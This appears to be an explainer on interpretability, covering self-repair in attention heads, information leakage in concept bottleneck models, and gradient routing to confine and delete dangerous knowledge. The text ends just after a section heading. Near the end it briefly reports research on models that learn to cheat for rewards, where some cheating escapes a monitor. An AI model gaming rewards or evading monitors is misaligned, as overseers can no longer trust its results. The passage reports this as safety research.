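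Another common way to read a head is to multiply its output by the model's final matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. This works for name-mover head 9.9. The correct name was among the 30 words it promoted most in 99.5% of 1,000 prompts. According to InversionView, four earlier heads also carry a name, but that name was never among the 30 words they promoted most or the 30 they suppressed most. Their output is an input to later heads and doesn't have to resemble a word prediction.

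Heads can also interfere with each other without any useful exchange. Researchers believe that models represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which they call superposition. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120° apart. A head that reads along the first direction then receives

$$f_1-\tfrac12 f_2-\tfrac12 f_3.$$

When an attention head reads the direction of one feature, other active features distort the reading if their directions overlap with that direction. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.04, but the space may hold far more than 768 features. A head that reads a single direction can therefore pick up small amounts of many unrelated features.

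### How other components make up for a missing head

If heads depend on each other in this way, removing one changes the input of every later component. The later components sometimes change their output to make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the predicted word, and its total effect is the amount that score falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers.

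The difference came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than usual, and from the late feed-forward layers, which lowered the leading word's score less than they normally do. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

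Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

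Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the same head could be repaired on one token and not on another. On some tokens, removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair doesn't require any other component to respond. Before a transformer scores the vocabulary, it divides the final vector by a factor *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor *S′* is smaller and everything else counts for more:

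$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, and removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 shrinks the vector so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

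Neurons in the feed-forward layers account for some of the rest. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Often a few neurons account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the selected tokens, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of a tested head's direct effect. But which neurons matter differs between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

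### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what the compensating components do while the model is intact. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat them as backups, largely dormant until something fails. They removed the three main name-mover heads from the *Mary* and *John* circuit. The model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held those eight heads at their normal output, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups accounted for a substantial part of the repair.

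Single-head ablation is poor at finding backup heads. When it was used to rank all heads by importance, a random backup had only a 60% chance of ranking above a random other head, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Gong and colleagues instead measured each head's effect before and after removing the name movers and ranked the heads by the increase, which raised the figure to 94%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the response is specific to the name movers. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the figure to 98%, so the response is not a side effect of rescaling. The results outside this circuit are much weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of circuit, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

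Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases that opposition. They tested this in four models of seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the activity of these core neurons by a dose λ, where a neuron has its normal value for the statement at λ = 1 and its value for a matching statement of the opposite kind at λ = −1. They then measured how much each of 81 later components (neurons and other directions in the weights) contributed to the correct verdict.

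A backup that switches on after a failure should contribute a constant amount up to some threshold and more beyond it. Instead, the contributions roughly followed straight lines:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of them, meaning their contribution rises as the core signal weakens. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

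The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may not be typical. However, they also tested the *Mary* and *John* circuit, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with much of what Gong and colleagues measured. The backups responded more strongly as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, and a component with a negative slope can still contribute positively in the intact model, as the backups did. A gradual response fits constant opposition better than a switch, but the evidence for heads is limited to one circuit in a small model.

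### What removing a single head can show

A small drop after an ablation doesn't prove that the head is unused, because self-repair or rescaling may have hidden the loss.

The replacement value matters as well. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to the midpoint of 2 removes the distinction. A common form of ablation sets it to zero instead. For the true statement, this pushes the neuron past its value for the false one, which corresponds to λ = −2 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use. For the false statement, zero corresponds to λ = 2, so the ablation doubles the signal it was supposed to remove.

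Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation. They still see some use in ablating single heads, because repair is usually incomplete and the most important heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when other components offset part of the effect of removing them. An analyst is more likely to misclassify heads of moderate importance.

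Removing groups of heads can expose backups, but the analyst needs some idea of which group to remove, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Ablation results for one version of a model also may not hold after further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* found that self-repair of name-mover head 9.9 increased as fine-tuning on the name task continued.

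As a tentative explanation, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning adds backup name movers over time.

### Keeping streams apart by design

Some of these problems would disappear if heads could not write over the information that other heads read. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, built a transformer with two streams at each position. The token stream $X_T$ holds the original token embedding and never changes. The context stream $X_E$ starts at zero and receives all updates:

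$$X_E^{\,l}=X_E^{\,l-1}+\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,X_T)+\mathrm{FFN}(X_T+X_E).$$

The feed-forward layers read the sum of the two streams but write only to the context stream, so the token stream stays intact until the model merges the two at the output. Since the values come from the token stream, a head can copy only original embeddings. This rules out value composition, and a large attention weight on a token means that the head copies that token.

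Kerce and Fox trained four small models, each with six layers of six heads, on simple children's stories. In their main design, each head also works within its own slice of the vector. The last column below converts the difference in loss into perplexity.

| Design | Parameters | Validation loss | Perplexity compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 | – |
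| Frozen token stream | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 3% higher |
| Frozen token stream, separate heads (main design) | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 10% higher |
| Frozen token stream, separate heads and feed-forward layers | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 34% higher |

Models with stricter separation predict text less well. But they are also smaller, which accounts for an unknown share of the difference in the table. The table also doesn't show whether separation would hurt prediction more or less in models large enough to be useful.

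To test whether the main design keeps functions apart, Kerce and Fox used sentences such as *Tim saw a key and a box. He used it*, where *it* should refer to the key. When they suppressed the heads most sensitive to word order, the preference for the key over the box fell by 0.16 standard deviations in the main design and by 0.67 in the standard transformer. They measured this preference from attention weights, not from the model's answers, so the result shows that the main design's attention patterns are easier to separate but doesn't show that its behaviours are.

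Only the token stream is isolated by construction. The queries and keys still depend on context, so a head's output can carry information about tokens it doesn't attend to. The causal mask also makes the head's attention weights depend on position. The context stream collects the output of every head and feed-forward layer, as the residual stream does in a standard transformer.

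## Concept bottlenecks that carry more than their concepts

Kerce and Fox separated their streams by removing connections. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in their current form in 2020, rely on training for a similar separation. One network, the concept encoder, takes an input such as a photograph of a bird and scores each concept on a fixed list, for example *black wings* or *medium-sized*. Another network, the label predictor, names the species from these scores alone.

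The design lets people inspect the middle step and correct it. If the encoder gives a brown bird a high score for black wings, an ornithologist can set that score to zero and rerun the label predictor. For this to work properly, the score has to reflect only the colour of the wings. Training doesn't guarantee that, as with the red-beak module in the first section. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that, in the worst case, a score could encode the entire photograph.

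### How a score can encode the label

Suppose a model has to tell sparrows from finches, and its only concept is whether the bird faces left. Both species face left half the time, so the concept's true value gives no information about the species. The encoder gives each bird a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as *faces left*.

| Photograph | True concept | Score | Species predicted from the score |
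|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow facing left | 1 | 0.9 | Sparrow |
| Finch facing left | 1 | 0.7 | Finch |
| Sparrow facing right | 0 | 0.3 | Sparrow |
| Finch facing right | 0 | 0.1 | Finch |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A flexible label predictor can also learn which species goes with each of the four scores and name the species correctly every time. If someone then replaces the scores with the true concept values, sparrows and finches that face the same way produce the same input, and label accuracy falls to 50%.

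Joint training, in which both networks learn together, rewards such codes. It minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}},$$

where λ sets the weight of the concepts. With the usual logarithmic loss, the scores in the table add an average of 0.23 to the concept loss but reduce the label loss from 0.69 to almost zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total unless λ exceeds 3. Raising λ further doesn't remove the incentive, because scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 encode the species just as well and add only 0.015. That code would pay off up to a λ of about 46.

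Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) that leakage fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero, and that models with λ above about 10 often learned the task poorly. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts from the list, and in seven of nine when the label depended on the concepts in a way that a linear label predictor couldn't represent. In both cases, the encoder can lower the label loss by supplying what the concepts or the predictor lack.

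### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept *i*, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it, and *Y* the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage in terms of mutual information as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

In the bird example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. Inter-concept leakage means that the representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value does:

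$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

For example, the score for *black wings* might depend partly on the colour of the belly. This can help the model, since the label predictor has a second source for the belly colour if the encoder gets the belly concept wrong.

Parisini and colleagues turn both definitions into scores. Their task score for one concept is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right),$$

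which is 1 in the bird example, the highest possible value. Their inter-concept score is similar but compares pairs of predicted concepts with pairs of true ones. In soft models trained on eight versions of five datasets, the task score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when the true concepts replaced their scores. The inter-concept score had a weaker correlation in seven of the eight.

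These scores have blind spots. The task score looks at one concept at a time, so it misses a label that two concepts reveal only in combination, like the product *st* in the first section's toy network. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what all the scores together reveal about the label beyond the true concepts:

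$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C).$$

One way to estimate this leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. The result depends on the type of classifier, and some estimates came out negative, even though leakage cannot be negative.

Measures based on concept scores also fail if the model doesn't use those scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a task score of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. The second score is low because the energy-based model predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

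### What accuracy can reveal

Simpler tests look for accuracy that the true concepts can't explain. One compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from those concepts alone. Almudévar and colleagues did this with MPI3D, a set of pictures that vary in a few known factors. The models had to predict an object's shape, and the concept list left out two factors, one of which helps to predict the shape. All models predicted the listed concepts perfectly. Two designs that pass on only binary concepts predicted the right shape 24.2% of the time, so that is roughly the accuracy the concepts allow. A standard soft model reached 99.9%, so most of its accuracy came from leakage.

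This test needs a good estimate of the ceiling. If the label depends nonlinearly on the concepts, a linear classifier will set the ceiling too low. The test can also miss leakage, since a model that predicts its concepts badly may leak and still score below the ceiling.

Another approach is to give the model concepts that are irrelevant to the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used the concepts *is a 4* and *is a 5* to predict whether a digit is odd or even, in a dataset without 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always false, so any accuracy above guessing must come from the exact values of the concept scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test with uninformative concepts. Soft scores gave high accuracy, and rounding them to 0 or 1 lowered it to about 50%, which is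 no better than guessing.

Real datasets rarely contain completely irrelevant concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, therefore rank the concepts by their correlation with the label, starting with the weakest. They train one classifier on the predicted values of the first few concepts and another on the true values, then repeat the comparison as they add concepts. If the classifiers trained on predicted values do better on average, those values contain extra information about the label.

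High accuracy is even less informative when the concept list is long. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in an image embedding, it can very probably still separate them using scores for random concepts, as long as the number of concepts is of the same order as the number of embedding dimensions. With that many concepts, the scores contain enough of the embedding to identify the class, whatever the designer names them.

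### Tests with shuffled concept labels

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026), Park tested several designs by shuffling the concept annotations among the training images and retraining. After shuffling, an image's annotations carry no information about it, so a model that predicts labels only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns come from another experiment in the same paper, which used the real annotations.

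| Design | Accuracy, shuffled | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, real, after 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-class | 1.0% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| Hard | 1.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Stochastic | 5.0% | not included | not included |
| Label-free | 65.3% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

The hard model passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor. Park's latent-class model does the same but also learns which concepts tend to occur together, so correcting one updates the others. Neither showed signs of leakage. The stochastic model, which represents dependencies between concepts with a continuous distribution, leaked slightly.

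The label-free model leaked strongly. Such models need no human annotations, because a language model writes the concept list and CLIP estimates how well each concept matches each picture. The label predictor then uses continuous concept scores. The model was as accurate with shuffled concepts as with real ones, so its accuracy doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

The shuffling test shows what a design *can* do, which may differ from what it does with good annotations. The label-free method normally discards concepts it fails to learn, but Park had to turn this filter off because it would have removed every shuffled concept. The last column is better evidence about normal use, since true information about the concepts made the label-free model worse. Part of that drop may come from the choice of replacement values, because no value of a continuous similarity score naturally means *present*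 or *absent*.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which are rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, so the encoder can leak information only through its mistakes. If it wrongly predicts a red beak mainly for finches, the error is a clue to the species. For this reason, Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating hard concepts as a complete solution. Training the label predictor separately on the true concepts adds a further safeguard, because the predictor then never learns to use such clues.

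Hard concepts reduce accuracy only slightly if the concept list is long and informative. With small or standard image encoders, Park's hard models were 0.3 points less accurate than soft ones on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and 1.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The latent-class model beat the soft model on both, by 4.8 and 0.7 points, so binary concepts need not reduce accuracy if the model uses the dependencies between them. On MPI3D, where the list omits information required for the task, binary designs lost three quarters of their accuracy.

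Almudévar and colleagues keep the scores continuous but, for each concept *j*, penalise $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that the score $Z_j$ contains about the image *X* beyond the true concept $C_j$. In practice, the penalty for a binary concept is the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise to the scores, which makes small differences hard to use. The table shows the effect of stronger penalties. Leaked information is the fraction by which the scores reduce uncertainty about factors missing from the concept list.

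| Penalty | MPI3D, leaked information | MPI3D, accuracy | CUB, leaked information | CUB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The low penalty removed more than half of the leaked information on MPI3D and lowered accuracy by only seven points. On Shapes3D, a similar dataset, a leak of 2.5% was enough for 100% accuracy, although the concepts alone support only about 30%. A small leak can therefore account for most of a model's performance. The penalty is less effective on natural photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest setting reduced the leak only from 18.5% to 17.6% and lowered accuracy by three points.

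Hybrid models put the extra information in a side channel, a set of unlabelled activations that the label predictor can use alongside the concept scores. This preserves accuracy, but the predictor may come to rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts.

Concept embedding models, a related design, represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found more leaked information in these vectors (43.2%) than in an ordinary network with no concept training (35.0%). Parisini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such a model remained about as accurate on CUB after its designers removed up to 90% of the concepts, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little to its accuracy.

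### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because users are unlikely to accept the large loss of accuracy that eliminating it can cause. Annotation is expensive, and annotators rarely know in advance every concept that a task will need. If the list for an animal classifier lacks *scales*, the remaining concepts may not be enough to identify a reptile. The image then contains information about the label that the true concepts don't, which is written formally as $I(Y;X\mid C) > 0$. A model without leakage can't use this information, however well it learns the concepts.

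Controlled leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign, has to meet two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction replaces and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone, with

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $R$ stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. The left condition requires the residuals to contain everything about the label that the concepts miss. The right condition requires the replaceable part to be as informative as the true concept. If the residual held a second copy of the concept, the replaceable part would add no information, and corrections might not change the predicted label.

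To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the label loss, computed with every concept set to its true value, to the training objective. The main test used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra activations reached 73.3% label accuracy, while a model with minimal leakage reached 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model's label accuracy rose further as true concept values replaced its predicted scores.

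The hybrid model also seemed to weigh the concepts similarly to the minimal-leakage model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. The average was 4.5 for two minimal-leakage models trained from different random starting points, and only 2.0 for the minimal-leakage model and a hybrid model trained without the extra term.

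### Whether people can still correct the model

Leakage often prevents correction, though these results show that it doesn't always. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models that both had perfect concept and label accuracy on a dataset of simple shapes. When they replaced all scores with the true concepts, one model's label accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell to about 33%. Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky models, including the large hybrid without the extra loss term, stopped benefiting from corrections when the concept list was incomplete.

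The effect of correcting a concept depends largely on where the extra information is. A correction leaves the side channel of a hybrid model untouched, but in an ordinary soft model the score holds both the concept and the leak, so correcting it erases the leak. On an animal dataset with nine of its 85 concepts, soft models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term were initially more accurate than the minimal-leakage model but became less accurate as corrections were applied.

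Even if correcting a concept improves accuracy, that doesn't prove that the model uses the concept as intended. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, one for *present* and one for *absent*, and a correction selects between them. On two of five datasets, including CUB, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the true concept contained more information about the label than the other. Correcting the concept can then raise accuracy simply by selecting the more informative vector.

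Parisini and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the hidden information about spread. Benign leakage would solve this problem by moving that information into a residual, but the doctor still couldn't see or correct it, even if it determined the recommendation.

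The difference in accuracy on the bird data means that, on at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid model was right and the minimal-leakage model was wrong. Since their concept predictions were about equally good, most of this advantage probably came from the 500 unlabelled activations. Someone inspecting the weights could miss this, because even when each familiar concept has a large weight, many small weights on the unlabelled activations can together decide the prediction.

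Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. This is true if an explanation has to cover everything that makes a bird a sparrow. But a hard model's prediction follows entirely from the concepts it displays, so a person can trace why it answered *sparrow* even when the answer is wrong. The hybrid model gains accuracy but loses this property.

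For high-risk uses, Parisini and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Espinosa Zarlenga. They argue that if the available concepts can't predict the label well, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves some safety concerns open, accepting that leakage may severely weaken corrections when new data differ from the training data. Leakage may also help a model exploit accidental correlations, which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts but treats as a general problem of neural networks.

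Nearly all of these experiments also simulate the human by inserting the annotated values, so every correction is right. When Park made 20% of the corrections wrong, the hard model's average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections on CUB fell from 96% to 83%. Preventing leakage makes the effect of a correction predictable, but a wrong correction can still lower accuracy.

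## Knowledge that escapes the parameters assigned to it

Developers can try to restrict where a neural network stores what it learns. For example, they might want to release a language model that knows ordinary biology but can't help anyone make a virus more dangerous. They can try to confine the dangerous knowledge to a few chosen parameters during training and then delete those parameters. The knowledge has leaked if the remaining parameters have also learned some of it.

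Removing the dangerous text before training would be simpler, but filters miss some of it, and the model learns from what they miss. Confinement is therefore most useful if it also works for text that nobody has labelled as dangerous.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the model's error and computes a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply this signal by factors that depend on the training example:

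$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here *L* is the error, *v* is a unit of the network, and the sum covers the units *u* that receive *v*'s output. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 blocks the signal. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network contributes to each prediction but only part of it learns from the result.

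Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. The method has three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: on selected tokens in the forest stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that mostly the new neurons learn.
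3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering was the most robust method when the researchers retrained the models on a few forest stories. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

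### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In their main test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons to Spanish. The table shows how the model treats each kind of text.

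| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | Whole network runs | Gradients of the general parameters become zero | Assigned only |
| Unlabelled, mostly English | Whole network runs | Normal | Assigned and general |
| Confirmed English | Runs without the assigned parameters | Normal | General only |

The last row teaches the model to handle English without the assigned parameters, so that deleting them does less harm.

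The original method blocks the signal at the outputs of neurons, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. It still lets labelled text update the matrices that write each layer's output into the residual stream. Selective gradient masking computes all gradients normally, then discards those of the general parameters. In the Spanish test, it removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the original method at every rate of missing labels.

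### Measuring the leak

To express leakage as a number, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that relates the amount of Spanish in training to the model's loss on Spanish. They then trained a model with selective gradient masking, deleted its assigned parameters, and found the point on the curve with the same loss:

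$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run}}$$

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every Spanish token that the filter misses.

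At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the assigned heads and neurons, whose number per layer stayed the same, made up a shrinking share of the network.

A model with a leakage of 0.007 can keep more than 0.7% of its Spanish ability, because the first million tokens of a language improve a model far more than a million tokens added later. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can push the probabilities of Spanish words close to zero, which raises the loss even if some knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere by adjusting the score of each vocabulary entry after deletion, but they leave the correction out of the leakage measure to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

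### Absorption

Unlabelled Spanish can update every parameter, yet surprisingly little knowledge of Spanish ends up in the general ones. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption, in which labelled examples create useful features in the assigned parameters. Those features also reduce the error in predicting related unlabelled text, so training pushes the other parameters less towards learning the same features.

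Suppose a model's answer to a question in Spanish is *a* + *b*, where *a* is an assigned parameter and *b* a general one. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. Labelled examples change only *a*, while unlabelled examples change both by the same small amount. If 80% of the examples have labels, *a* changes on every example and *b* on one in five, so *a* grows five times as fast. Learning stops when they add up to 1, with *a* at 5/6 and *b* at 1/6. Deleting *a* reduces the answer to 1/6. A filtered model has only *b* and sees only the unlabelled examples, but keeps learning until *b* reaches 1.

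In a real network, the effect could be stronger if unlabelled Spanish also produces larger gradients in the assigned parameters. To test this, Shilov and colleagues gave a trained model new stories without masking and divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the assigned parameters than in the general ones, and English stories did the opposite. Spanish also produced much larger gradients in the assigned parameters than English did.

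The general parameters, however, received gradients of similar size from both languages. If only size mattered, Spanish would still change them considerably. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, but they did not measure it. They also tested a model trained with complete labels, so the test shows which parameters unlabelled text would update after the parameters have specialised, but not how they specialise when labels are missing.

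Other experiments fit the explanation. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which the token *California* could update only one entry of the residual stream in most layers. *Oregon*, *Texas* and *Sacramento* became associated with the same entry, although nobody had routed them there. An older design called DEMix instead has one module for labelled text and another for everything else. Only one runs at a time, so the module for labelled text cannot reduce the error on unlabelled text. When labels were incomplete, deleting the module for labelled text made the model better at forest stories, because the other module had learned from far more text.

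### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They relied on Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, so articles on medicine or chemistry could contain unlabeled biology. The table gives each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the training compute.

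| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering improved general knowledge because the compute it saved went to training on other articles. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but it slightly reduced general knowledge.

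Most of the biology knowledge was missing even before the deletion, when the penalty was already 85%. The assigned parameters were probably too few to learn the subject well, and the masking had stopped labelled biology articles from training the rest of the network. The network therefore came closer to never learning biology than to storing it and then having it removed. A looser version, with more assigned neurons and some shared parameters, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. A developer who wants to offer the full model to trusted users would have to accept the looser version's weaker removal.

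A model with a high loss on a topic can also still have knowledge that a little training would bring back. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until their biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The model trained with selective gradient masking took 350 steps, as did the strictly filtered model, while the weakly filtered one took 325. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for the unwanted topic, took only 50. The masked model was slightly worse at general topics, which could have slowed its relearning. It took about as long to recover as weakly filtered models that were equally good at general topics, but its biology loss fell faster at first. Masking may therefore have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

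These models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Spanish and biology served as stand-ins. In the Spanish test, the masking didn't prevent labelled Spanish text from also updating the token embeddings, which stay in the model after deletion. Deletion also can't stop users from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in larger models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but did not repeat the leakage measurement. Each layer of these models had a small added module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A text on virology always updates the virology module, and it updates the rest of the network with a probability that the developer chooses. This probability was one half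 in the 800-million-parameter model, so some knowledge reaches the shared parameters by design.

Their main measure is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same loss. With labels on only half the data, the models scored 0.60 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for filtered models. General text also teaches a model to predict specialised text, so even perfect filtering would not lower the score to zero. With complete labels, the scores for the missing subjects fell as the models grew and stayed close to those of filtered models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. They think absorption probably explains the advantage when labels are missing, but say this still needs direct investigation.

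Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied a similar method to models that learn to cheat for rewards. In small test environments, routing the kinds of cheating a monitor detected also suppressed kinds it missed, which is consistent with absorption.

### Whether experts hold separate knowledge

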